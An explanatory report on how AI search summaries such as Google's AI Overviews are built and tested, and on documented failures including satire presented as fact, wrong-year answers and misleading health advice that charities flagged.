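# Public failures of AI search summaries and the gaps in testing they reveal

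## How AI search summaries are made and tested

An AI search summary is a machine-written answer, based at least partly on retrieved web pages, that a search engine shows with its results. Google calls its version AI Overviews and places it above the ordinary links. The company opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after a trial with volunteers. Microsoft's Bing and some smaller engines have similar features. Even after companies had tested these features, some summaries presented satire, out-of-date pages or dangerous advice as fact.

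AI Overviews has a very large audience, most of whom never chose the feature. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) put the number at more than a billion people in March 2025, and by July Google reported over 2 billion. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the figure as over 2 billion monthly users in August 2026. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the summaries off, but they can pick a "Web" filter after searching to see only links.

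The share of searches that produce a summary is harder to measure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending queries on Google from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned a summary for 13.7% of them, including 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Trending queries are not a random sample of what people type, so the share across all searches could be quite different. But Google handles billions of queries a day, so even a low error rate would produce many wrong summaries. If one in ten of one billion daily searches produced a summary, and one summary in a thousand contained an error, users would get 100,000 wrong summaries a day.

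### The forerunner

Google was putting answers above its links long before it had a language model to write them. One kind, the featured snippet, is a box that quotes a passage from a single web page. Even an accurate quotation can mislead. A screenshot that spread on Twitter in October 2021 showed the snippet for a search about what to do after a seizure. The box, with text from a University of Utah Health page, listed holding the person down and putting something in the person's mouth. The original page listed those actions under a heading that told readers not to do them, but the snippet left out the heading.

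In May 2024, Google said AI Overviews were about as accurate as snippets. But the two can go wrong in different ways. A snippet quotes a single page, so a reader who doubts it can check that page. An AI summary is written in new sentences, and each one often combines material from several pages.

### From query to summary

An invented query, "can I walk to Pellow Island at low tide", illustrates the process. In this example, walkers for years safely crossed a causeway to the island for two hours either side of low tide, but last winter a storm broke it and the council closed it. Three pages matter: the council's closure notice, a walker's 2019 blog post with the old crossing times, and a forum thread in which somebody jokes that the local crabs will carry visitors over for a small fee.

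The process begins with triggering, the decision whether to show a summary for a query. Google's stated rule is that a summary should appear only where it is "additive to classic Search", in the words of its *AI features and your website*, and where its systems have high confidence in the answer. Google also aims to keep summaries off dangerous topics and may withhold them on breaking news. The Pellow Island query looks like holiday planning. If the system classes it that way, a summary appears even though an outdated answer could lead to someone drowning.

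The next step is retrieval, which Google described along with the later steps in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* (November 2026). *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the main passages. The system starts from the ranked results of an ordinary search, checks that they are relevant to the query, and gives the model snippets from those pages. The model may also run other searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

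Errors can arise at this stage, before the model writes anything. The council may have titled its notice "Temporary Prohibition of Pedestrian Traffic" and not mentioned walking or tides, so the 2019 blog post ranks higher. A fan-out search for "Pellow Island tide times" may return a timetable for a different Pellow Island. The notice may also be ineligible, since Google must have indexed a page and be able to show it with a snippet. In June 2026, Google began testing a control that lets owners keep their sites out of AI answers, which it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. If the council uses this control, the AI summary can still draw on the blog post but not on the notice that corrects it.

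The model then composes the answer. AI Overviews uses a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Suppose the notice did rank well and includes the sentence "Until January, walkers could cross for two hours either side of low tide." A summary that drops the first two words would present the old crossing times as current advice. Context can also be lost earlier, because the model works from snippets. A passage cut off from its heading, as in the seizure case, may reach the model without its warning.

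The system then attaches citations. According to Google, the model writes the response and then links to pages that support it, a step the company calls corroboration. When choosing which links to show, Google also considers whether the layout is clear and the sources are diverse. So the summary might correctly report that the causeway is closed but link to the 2019 blog post. A careful reader who clicks the link to check the summary would find crossing times there and may well believe the blog.

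Last, Google runs checks on the response and displays it. The display can mislead, because Google's results page cuts long summaries short. The crawler that Xu and colleagues built had to click "Show more" to collect full texts. An accurate summary could still send someone onto the causeway if it opens with the beauty of the walk and doesn't mention the closure until its fifth sentence.

### What Google has not disclosed

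Outsiders know least about what triggers a summary. Google describes in general terms where it withholds summaries, but Xu and colleagues point out that it publishes no criteria, thresholds or list of topics. They found markedly fewer summaries on politically sensitive subjects and suspect an editorial policy that Google has not announced.

How AI Overviews chooses its sources is also partly unclear. In the same study, 29.8% of the sites it cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of a selection mechanism separate from Google's ranking. Fan-out is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gap, since a page that does not rank for the user's query can rank first for one the model generated. Google says fan-out brings in a wider set of links than a classic search, but the published figures do not show how much of the gap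 it explains.

Google's March 2025 document names testing methods but gives no sample sizes, pass marks or error rates. Pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, may change some of this. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 3 December 2026 to explain publicly how it selects pages for attribution, monitors the accuracy of those attributions and approaches factuality. The November document covers the same subjects. However, under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google may leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. It must then tell the CMA what it left out and why.

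### Grounding and accuracy

Google uses "grounding" for the technique of having the model work from retrieved pages. For anyone checking the results, a statement is grounded if the pages cited for it support it. A statement is accurate if it is true, whatever its citation. It can have either property without the other, as four possible sentences about Pellow Island show.

| | The cited page supports it | The cited page does not support it |
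|---|---|---|
| True | "The causeway is closed to walkers", with a link to the council's notice | "The causeway is closed to walkers", with a link to a hotel page that has only room prices |
| False | "Walkers can cross for two hours either side of low tide", with a link to the 2019 blog post | "A warden leads free crossings every day", with a link to the council's notice, which has nothing about a warden |

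The hotel link does no harm to a reader who believes the sentence, but it gives a sceptical reader nothing to check the sentence against. The invented warden is what people usually mean by a language model "hallucinating", and a tester can spot it immediately by comparing the sentence with the cited page. The error in the crossing times is harder to catch. The times were correct when the blogger published them in 2019, so comparing them with the cited blog won't reveal it. A tester has to know about the storm or look for a newer page.

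In May 2024 Google wrote that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because they show only information that top web results back up. This claim is about grounding, and even if it always held, it would not rule out the crossing times. Reputable sources don't guarantee a faithful summary either. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites was largely independent of the fidelity of the claims.

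In the same post, Google said errors usually occur because the system misreads the query, misreads a nuance of language on a page, or has little good information to draw on. A query on which little reliable material exists is called a data void, and weak or joking pages dominate its search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 and developed it with the researcher danah boyd in the report *Data Voids*. They worried mainly that manipulators could fill the gap on purpose, but a void can also occur without manipulation.

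Suppose someone asks whether it is possible to reach Pellow Island on stilts. No council has ever issued guidance on this, so the best match on the web is a joke reply about stilts in the forum thread about the crabs. Ranking does not help much, because it can only put the available pages in order. Some voids are temporary, as on the morning after the storm, when the council had not yet posted anything and every page about the causeway was out of date. In either case, the safest remedy is for the system to decline to produce a summary at the triggering step and show only the links. Google reported in its March 2025 document that it had made changes with that aim.

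### Testing before release

Companies usually put a feature like this through several kinds of test, and Google names versions of most of them among its own methods. They look for different things:

- Fixed question sets: engineers run the same list of questions through each version of the system, to find out how often it is right on average and whether a change has made it better or worse.
- Human raters: people grade answers against written guidelines, often with two versions side by side, to find answers that are unhelpful, badly sourced or worse than before.
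- Red-teaming: testers try deliberately to make the system fail, to find harmful answers that ordinary questions seldom bring out.
- Live-traffic tests: the company shows the feature to a small share of real users, to find problems with queries that no tester thought of.
- Staged rollout: the company widens access group by group or country by country, to find remaining problems while the audience is small and the feature is still easy to withdraw.

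Google tested AI Mode, a separate conversational version of search, internally and with trusted testers. In March 2025, it released AI Mode as an opt-in experiment, starting with paying subscribers.

The earlier stages tend to miss rare questions because they test relatively few queries. If one search in a million is about walking to Pellow Island, a random sample of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including at least one such search. But if Google ran a live-traffic test on 1% of a billion searches in a day, the question would come up about ten times.

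But an error that comes up may not be noticed. The company's logs hold the query, the summary and whatever the user clicked. A user who believes the old crossing times and stops searching leaves much the same record as one who got a correct answer, so someone still has to judge the text. Asked about AI Mode, Robby Stein of Google said the company evaluates content offline with real people and also looks at actual responses online, according to Search Engine Journal. Stein told a CNN podcast that Google calls an answer that mixes up information a "loss", as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026). The count of losses depends on how many a rater, an engineer or a user recognises.

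Testing also has to continue after release, because the system keeps changing. In November 2026 Google announced an update that brought a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, into Search, a couple of days after it had begun rolling out a broad change to its ranking. Schwartz objected that two systems so closely integrated should not change at the same time. When they do, an outsider who sees an answer get worse can hardly tell which change was responsible. Engineers usually run regression tests, which repeat known failures after each change to see whether any have returned, but these cover only failures that someone has already recorded.

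## Cases of satire, jokes and stale pages presented as fact

Outsiders found most of the recorded failures. Users posted screenshots of absurd answers, and reporters then looked for the pages behind them. Six of these errors have become well known. Four began as jokes and one as a false edit to Wikipedia. In the sixth, Google's summaries gave the wrong year even though there was no bad source to copy.

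### Eating rocks

In May 2024, within days of their US launch, AI Overviews recommended eating rocks. Molloy (2024), in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion*, reports that one query was "how many rocks should I eat each day". The summary cited "UC Berkeley geologists" as advising people to eat at least one small rock a day. The wording varied between searches. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports a first-hand test that returned a recommendation of one to three rocks per day.

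The Onion, an American satirical publication, invented the geologists in a 2021 article. By the end of its first paragraph, the article is hard to mistake for health advice. It suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream and warns about people who went to hospital after trying to eat boulders.

Google's summary, however, linked to a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduces the headline and opening paragraph and links to the full article. ResFrac posted it because the Onion's photograph showed a geophysicist who advises the company. The page's text didn't name the Onion until May 2024, when ResFrac added a note that begins "Welcome to our AI visitors!" Before then, the company appeared to be passing on advice from geologists.

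Google said that practically nobody had asked the question before and that hardly any serious page dealt with it, which made it a data void. It added that the summary "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites on the subject. The answer was grounded in that source but false. The link to ResFrac's own page suggests that the search system retrieved the copy and the model summarised it, although ResFrac called the episode a case study in how satire can confuse language models in training.

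Ben Collins, the Onion's chief executive, was among those who noticed. The copy had been online for about three years. The summary could have appeared to any American user from the launch in mid-May, and Platformer found it gone about two weeks later. Volunteers in the earlier trial might also have seen it if any of them asked the same question.

### Glue on pizza, twice

When people asked that same week how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, the summary advised them to "add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce" for extra tackiness. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the tip to a comment that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) also pointed to an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Google later conceded that the advice came from a discussion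 forum.

This joke was never labeled as a joke. Someone who opened the thread at least had the username as a clue. Outside the thread, the sentence reads like a real cooking tip, with a quantity, an ingredient and a reason.

The pizza query was also much more ordinary than the one about rocks. Platformer called it a straightforward use of Google that the older search engine had handled well. A data void is a poor explanation here because there are plenty of serious pages about pizza. The system retrieved a joke despite those pages, and no later step removed it.

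News coverage of the glue-on-pizza error then became a source for the same error. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, made a pizza with glue, and Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* was one of the blog posts that linked to her article. In June 2024 Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reported that the summary recommended glue again, this time based on news articles about the original mistake. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that The Verge got a similar answer that cited Notopoulos's article.

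Those articles accurately reported that Google had recommended an eighth of a cup of glue, but the summary repeated the amount without saying that the recommendation was a mistake. The query made this error more likely because it assumes that some amount of glue is right. In May there was an obscure joke on the subject online, and by June well-known publications had also run articles repeating the same figure to make fun of it.

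Android Authority ran McMillen's query and got no AI Overview, but it did get a featured snippet that highlighted "an eighth of a cup" from a recent news story. A system that only quotes can therefore make the same mistake, as the seizure snippet did in 2021. Fortune reporters tried several searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no summary either. Reports of the second error appeared about three weeks after those of the first, but nobody has established when the second error began or how many users saw it.

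### Cwmbran's roundabouts

Cwmbran is a new town in south Wales with a lot of roundabouts. Ben Black runs the community news site Cwmbran Life and used to publish a fake story on it every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the number and quoted a resident who didn't exist.

On 1 April 2025 Black looked up his old stories on Google and found an AI Overview that presented the made-up record as real. According to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* (2025), the summary claimed that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. The article does not give his exact query.

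Black marked the story as a prank on the afternoon he published it, but by the next day a larger national news site had taken it without permission, and he could never get that version removed. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* found that Yahoo News UK still carried a 2020 article summarising the hoax as fact. Search results suggested that the news agency UPI had once run one too. LearnDrive, a site for learner drivers, also repeated the claim, and its article appears beneath the AI summary in Black's screenshot.

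The system failed to act on Black's label only if the summary drew on his own page, because the copies did not include the label. Black thought Google had used his article, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether it did. Silicon UK dates the label to 2025, after Black had found the summary. If that were right, the missing label would be the obvious explanation for the error. The BBC, which interviewed Black, dates the label to 2020, so its account is the better one to follow.

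The hoax went unlabelled for a few hours on Black's site and for five years elsewhere. It is not known how long Google's summary had included it. Black says he had forgotten the story and found the summary only because he looked on account of the date.

### Cape Breton's time zone

Cape Breton, an island at the eastern end of Nova Scotia, keeps the same time as the rest of the province. In June 2025, a Google search for "does Cape Breton have its own time zone" produced a summary that described a new zone 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. The invented figures add up to the real half-hour difference between those two places.

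Google's AI repeated claims from a July 2024 article about a "new, more annoying time zone" in the Beaverton, a Canadian satire site. Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025) reported that Meta's AI search also presented the satire as fact. Asked the same question as Google's AI, Meta AI answered that residents felt ignored and wanted to assert their presence. This answer paraphrased a quotation the article had invented for Cape Breton's mayor, whom it described as speaking from a pizza restaurant.

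Here the source was the satirist's own site. Regular readers of the Beaverton know it is satire, and the headline would make most other people suspicious. Google announced in May 2024 that it had limited the use of satire and humour in AI Overviews. Whatever the limit was, it did not stop AI Overviews from using a page from a well-known satirical publisher a year later. Meta made the same mistake, which suggests that the problem is not specific to Google's design.

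Janel Comeau, the comedian who wrote the article, noticed the answers and posted them on 9 June. A day later the news reached a mailing list for people who maintain the time-zone data that computers use. Olson (2025), in *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, quoted Comeau's explanation and advised the list to be alert on 1 April 2026. When Daily Hive ran the search on 11 June, the summary was gone and Comeau's article was the second ordinary result. The false answer could have been available at any time in the 11 months since the Beaverton published the piece, but only the last few days are on record.

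### The wrong year

In early March 2025, a writer for BGR, a technology news site, asked Google "is it 2025". The AI Overview replied, "No, it is not currently the year 2025. The current year is 2024". BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) reports that the Wikipedia article cited in the answer begins "2025 is the current year". The answer was still wrong the following afternoon.

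The error became widely known only at the end of May, when a Reddit user posted another example. That summary had the right day and month but the wrong year. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) repeated the search on 28 May and also got 2024. Asking "What year is it?" returned just "2025", with no AI Overview, so whether a user got the right answer could depend on the phrasing.

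On Thursday 29 May, Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected more examples. When asked whether it was Tuesday, Google's summary gave the correct date but the wrong day, Wednesday. One version cited a page for this, but the link led to Google's homepage, which shows no date. Another summary stated that it both was and wasn't 2025.

Google had corrected the answer by 30 May, but Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) reported that the cited source kept changing. TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the correction worked only some of the time.

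In January 2026 an X user asked whether 2027 was next year, and Google's AI summary gave next year as 2026. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) reported on 7 January that Google seemed to have switched off the summary for that exact query, but that adding the words "AI Overview" brought the mistake back. About a week later, Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, still got a summary for the query without those words. It gave the current year as 2026 and then stated that "next year is 2028, and the year after that is 2027". Reddit users had been reporting wrong answers for well over a week.

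Google did not explain the cause. A language model has no clock, so unless it is given the date, it can only guess from its training data, which always ends some time in the past. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), one user described having to persuade the model that he was writing from the future. Another replied that models in AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, have no tools by default and so cannot look up the date.

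That can't be the whole explanation for AI Overviews, which does work from retrieved pages. The correct year was in the first sentence of the page cited in BGR's case. In the May example the day and month were right, so some information about the date had probably reached the model. The January answer began from the correct year and still went wrong. Two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the same mistake when Landymore tried them. Both denied that 2027 was next year, then corrected themselves within the same reply. Claude had just stated that it was 15 January 2026. A missing date may account for some of the wrong answers, but in others the model seems to have had the date and failed to use it.

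### Sam Altman's death

On 12 August 2026, Google Search falsely showed people who searched for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he had died that day. The date of death appeared on a card with his name, his picture and a short description from Wikipedia, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*.

The false report of Altman's death was not an AI search summary. McNeal's description fits a Google knowledge panel, a box of facts that Google's systems compile automatically from public sources, and the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *维基百科信息遭恶意篡改，谷歌搜索误显示OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼死讯* (2026) identifies it as one. Neither describes an AI Overview announcing the death. *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, attributes the error to "AI-powered search and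 knowledge panel", but the entry's text is itself AI-generated. Whether or not the event belongs in a database of AI incidents, it is not evidence of how often AI summaries fail.

The Altman case is good evidence that a false statement can persist after its source is corrected, because Wikipedia records the time of every edit. At 09:47 UTC, someone edited Altman's page to claim that he had been assassinated. Another editor corrected this at 10:29. Vandals kept returning, and the page was edited 22 times that day, compared with only five times earlier that month. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said volunteers had reversed each malicious edit within 1 to 43 minutes, according to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026). Wikipedia then barred new and inexperienced editors from changing the page.

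Users on X and Reddit spotted the date of death, and Google acknowledged the error some hours later. Nobody has published when the panel changed back. McNeal's article, published at 20:19 UTC, quotes Google's announcement that the date was no longer appearing. If the 09:47 edit was the first to report the death, the panel was wrong for at most about ten and a half hours. Google said that it had not made the change by hand and that vandalism of public sources can affect what Search displays.

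### How the context disappeared

Platformer suggested in May 2024 that Google could make considerable progress just by removing the Onion from its news sources. That would not have prevented the rocks answer, because Google had linked to ResFrac's copy of the joke. A list of satirical sites works only when the joke stays where its author published it, as Comeau's did. To catch a republished joke, the system would have to recognise the text itself, for instance by matching it to the Onion's original.

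Copying also makes errors harder to correct. Black and Wikipedia's volunteers both fixed their own pages within hours, but Black's label did not reach the news sites that had copied the story, and the correction to Altman's page did not immediately reach Google's panel. The copies of Black's story were arguably more misleading than the original, since several sites repeating a claim can look like independent confirmation.

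The first glue answer drew on a forum joke that was not labelled as one. People on forums rarely say that they are joking, so a system has to infer it from the tone, the author or the implausibility of the claim. The articles cited in the second glue answer said plainly that the advice was wrong, but the summary left this out when it extracted the figure. Better-labelled sources would not have prevented that error or the one about the year, where the cited page was correct and clear.

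Comparing a summary with the page it cites would catch the wrong year, which Wikipedia contradicted, and probably the second glue answer. It would miss the errors about rocks and the time zone, because the cited pages did contain those claims. To catch those errors, a tester has to check whether the page was meant seriously.

### Faked screenshots

Some of the famous answers from May 2024 were fake. As real ones spread, people competed to post the most outlandish answers, and some fabricated their own. One screenshot appeared to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression, with a Reddit user as the source. The New York Times first reported it as real, then published a correction on 24 May after a Google spokeswoman said the answer was fake and had never appeared. Google later said the same of screenshots about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while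 pregnant.

The bridge story kept circulating anyway. A Quartz article listed it among the feature's viral failures, then a few lines later quoted Google's statement that the AI Overviews about depression never appeared. Platformer admitted that many of the most viral screenshots were fake but thought this was almost beside the point, because a product that had recommended eating rocks made nearly any screenshot believable. That explains why people were fooled, but the fakes matter to anyone keeping a record of failures, because a list that mixes real answers with invented ones is useless as evidence.

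A screenshot alone is weak evidence that an AI search summary gave a particular answer, because anyone can edit a web page's text in a browser before taking one. It also helps to check whether somebody else got the same answer independently, whether a page exists that would explain it, and what the company says. Some cases pass these checks better than others.

| Answer | Did someone else get it? | Page that would explain it | Google's response |
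|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rocks | Yes, Platformer | ResFrac's copy of the Onion article | Confirmed it |
| Glue, May 2024 | Yes, several users | A Reddit comment | Confirmed it |
| Glue, June 2024 | The Verge did; Android Authority and Fortune did not | News articles about the first error | General statement only |
| Cwmbran's record | No repeat reported | Black's story and its copies | Said it was looking into the matter |
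| Cape Breton's time zone | Not when Daily Hive tried two days later | The Beaverton article | None reported |
| Still 2024 | Yes, several publications | None; the page BGR saw cited gave the right year | Acknowledged it |
| Golden Gate Bridge | No repeat reported | None traced | Denied it |

Google advised anyone who came across a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. Getting the same summary is strong evidence that the screenshot is real, but failing to get it is only weak evidence of a fake, because summaries vary between users and between attempts, and because Google removes bad answers. The time zone summary had vanished by the time Daily Hive checked, so someone who followed Google's advice that day might have concluded that Comeau had made it up. Google's spokeswoman told The New York Times that some examples were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", which groups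 forgeries with answers that may have been real but couldn't be repeated.

A matching page doesn't prove that a screenshot is genuine either, since a forger could copy the page's details, but it makes a real error more plausible, especially if the page ranks highly for the query, as Comeau's did. The evidence for the Cwmbran and Cape Breton cases is weaker than for the rocks and wrong-year cases because it consists mainly of screenshots from the people who wrote the original jokes. Both are still probably genuine, because the source pages match the answers, Google is not reported to have disputed either one, and Meta's answer to the Cape Breton query contained details from the same article.

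Google's denials are somewhat credible because it holds the logs and because it admitted at the same time that the answers about rocks and glue were real. Outsiders, however, cannot check the denials. The dispute would be easier to resolve if the person who found an error had saved the full page, with the query, time, location and links, or had asked someone else to run the search immediately.

### What a case report can show

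A verified case proves that a failure happened. Even if such summaries are rare, one that cites Wikipedia for the opposite of what Wikipedia says is a counterexample to Google's claim that top web results back up its answers. A single case can also show how a failure happens, for example that satire can reach a summary through a software company's website.

Individual cases don't show how often summaries go wrong. A screenshot of the rocks answer would look the same whether five people or fifty thousand had seen it. Estimating the error rate requires choosing queries without knowing what answers they will get and counting the good summaries along with the bad, and collecting screenshots does neither. For the same reason, fewer stories about Bing than about Google don't mean that Bing is more accurate. Google has a far larger audience and attracts more reporters.

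The dates of the reports also don't show how long an error lasted. BGR described the wrong-year error in early March, and Android Authority described it in late May. The error may have lasted all that time, or it may have come and gone as the system changed. The gap does show that publicly reporting an error does not guarantee that it will stay fixed, or that anyone at the company has read about it.

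Reported errors are also unusual, because someone had to recognise them. Black and Comeau had written the jokes themselves, and everyone who asked whether it was 2025 already knew the answer. The answers about rocks and glue were absurd enough for almost any adult to notice and funny enough to share. It is harder to recognise an error when a summary gives last year's opening hours or an old version of a tax rule, because people who search for these usually don't know the answer, and a wrong one looks like a right one. Someone who arrives at a closed office because of such a summary may blame the office instead of the summary.

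## Cases of dangerous answers on health, emergencies and money

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into health errors in Google's AI Overviews that most readers would not have noticed. Its reporters ran medical searches and showed the summaries to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Another listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

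Charities had found some of these errors months earlier. In March 2025 Marie Curie, a charity for people at the end of life, and the Patient Information Forum, a British membership body for people who work in health information, held a meeting of 70 health organisations. The report that followed in May, the forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, includes the pancreatic cancer advice and a misleading answer about liver tests. According to the forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the report was presented to Google in July 2025, and the forum worked with the Guardian on its articles in early 2026. The newspaper's findings are therefore not independent of the charities'. Like the joke cases, neither set of findings shows how often summaries are wrong.

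### A diet for pancreatic cancer

The pancreas makes enzymes that digest food, and people with pancreatic cancer often lose weight because they absorb less of what they eat. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (2026) tells patients that the disease does not rule out any food. It advises those who have lost weight to avoid low-fat products and cook with butter, ghee or full-fat milk. The AI Overview gave the opposite advice, telling patients to avoid foods that many of them need to keep their weight up.

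A patient who followed the list would eat fewer calories and might lose more weight. Doctors may then judge the patient too weak for treatment. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect" for this reason. Specialists quoted in Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) said the advice could increase the risk of dying.

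The advice is easy to believe because people are often told to eat less fat. It may also seem to explain a patient's own experience, since a fatty meal can cause discomfort when someone has too few enzymes to digest it. The charity recommends taking more replacement enzymes with the meal and continuing to eat fat.

Nobody has shown that the summary harmed anyone, and none of these accounts identifies a patient who changed their diet because of it. The harm is still plausible, and the people best placed to judge think it is serious.

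### A liver result of 45

In early 2025, the charity British Liver Trust (2026) spotted a subtler problem in Google's answer to "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to the forum's report, the figures in the summary were accurate only for adult men and took no account of age or ethnicity. Three of the sources the summary cited were American and one was Indian.

One of the tests measures alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells. Suppose a woman has a result of 45 units per litre (U/L) and looks up the normal range. Mayo Clinic's *Liver function tests* (2025) gives 7 to 55. It adds that these figures are typical for adult men, that laboratories differ and that the ranges for women and children might be slightly different. If a summary kept the numbers but dropped these qualifications, it would match a reputable page, and she would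 conclude that her result was fine.

Whether a liver blood test result counts as normal depends on which limit is used. *Updated Reference Limits for Liver Blood Tests* (Åberg, Jula and colleagues, 2025) started with 5,412 people from a Finnish health survey and excluded anyone who had liver disease or risk factors for it, or who took medicines that might affect the results. It set the upper limit at the level that 97.5% of the remaining people did not exceed, which was 57 for men and 35 for women. The hospital laboratory in *Borderline liver enzyme patterns and their metabolic–inflammatory signatures* sets the limit at 35 for men and 25 for women.

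Even a single health service can use two limits for the same liver test. Nobes, Leith and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)*, describe an automated system in Tayside, Scotland, that orders more tests for any result above 30, although the local laboratory's standard limit is 55 for everyone. They explain that the usual limits are often too high, probably because some of the supposedly healthy people used to set them had undiagnosed liver disease.

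| Where the limit comes from | Upper limit for ALT (U/L) | A woman's result of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, adult men | 55 | Normal |
| Nobes and colleagues, standard Tayside limit | 55 | Normal |
| Nobes and colleagues, automated system | 30 | Leads to more tests |
| Åberg and colleagues, women | 35 | High |
| *Borderline liver enzyme patterns*, women | 25 | High |

Age can matter even more than sex. For another enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, *Comprehensive Analysis of Common Serum Liver Enzymes* uses an upper limit of 117 for adults but a range of 117 to 390 for children aged 3 to 15. A result of 300 is normal for a ten-year-old, but a parent who compared it with the adult limit would think it was more than twice the normal maximum.

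The forum's report also warns that the American and Indian figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of ten, but the ALT limits in the table differ by little more than a factor of two. Different units may explain some of the larger gap. The Mayo Clinic gives the range for albumin, a protein made in the liver, as 3.5 to 5.0 grams per decilitre. British laboratories report albumin in grams per litre, so the same range becomes 35 to 50.

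A normal result can give false reassurance even when the range is right for the patient. According to *Quality Standards for the Management of NAFLD*, British specialist recommendations on non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, ALT typically falls as scarring of the liver gets worse. People with cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, often have a normal result. In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust objected that the AI Overviews did not mention this. The trust fears that someone with serious liver disease will see a normal number and skip a follow-up appointment. Many people with the disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so they may have no other warning.

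Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, from what it could see, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". On the liver tests, Google and the charity could both be right. Laboratories do use a limit of 55, but it doesn't tell this woman whether she needs more tests. Advice to see a doctor also does little for someone who has just read that her result is normal. The diet advice is harder to defend because it was wrong for the patients it was meant for.

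Google removed the summary for the original liver question, but The Independent reported that searches such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) still produced one. As with the diet, the accounts describe how a patient could be harmed but do not identify anyone who was.

### Other health errors

The forum's report contains errors from about a dozen organisations. Some could plausibly hurt someone, while others are closer to ordinary mistakes.

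| Subject | What the summary contained | The charity's objection | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm being spied on" | Advice to take it seriously and identify the spy | People with psychosis often search for this | A stronger delusion |
| "Manic episode" | Mania lasts for a week | A week is the minimum, not the usual length | Someone ill for longer doesn't seek help |
| Baby beds | The Lullaby Trust, a charity for safer infant sleep, had worked with the company Purflo on a bed | It never had, and Purflo sells products that conflict with its advice | Parents buy an unsuitable product |
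| Skin reactions to radiotherapy | Redness | This describes white skin only | A patient with darker skin misses a reaction |
| Ginger for migraine | Apparent support for it as a treatment | The trials are old, small and unreliable | Probably little, unless it replaces effective treatment |
| Antibiotic resistance in Lyme disease | It can be a factor | There is no evidence that the bacteria develop it | Mainly confusion |

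The summaries on mania and radiotherapy each contain something true, since mania can last a week and irradiated skin can turn red. Someone checking them might find the same words on a medical page and pass them. But the Lullaby Trust could find no page that mentioned the partnership described in the baby bed summary. Readers still had little reason to doubt it, because charities often work with manufacturers.

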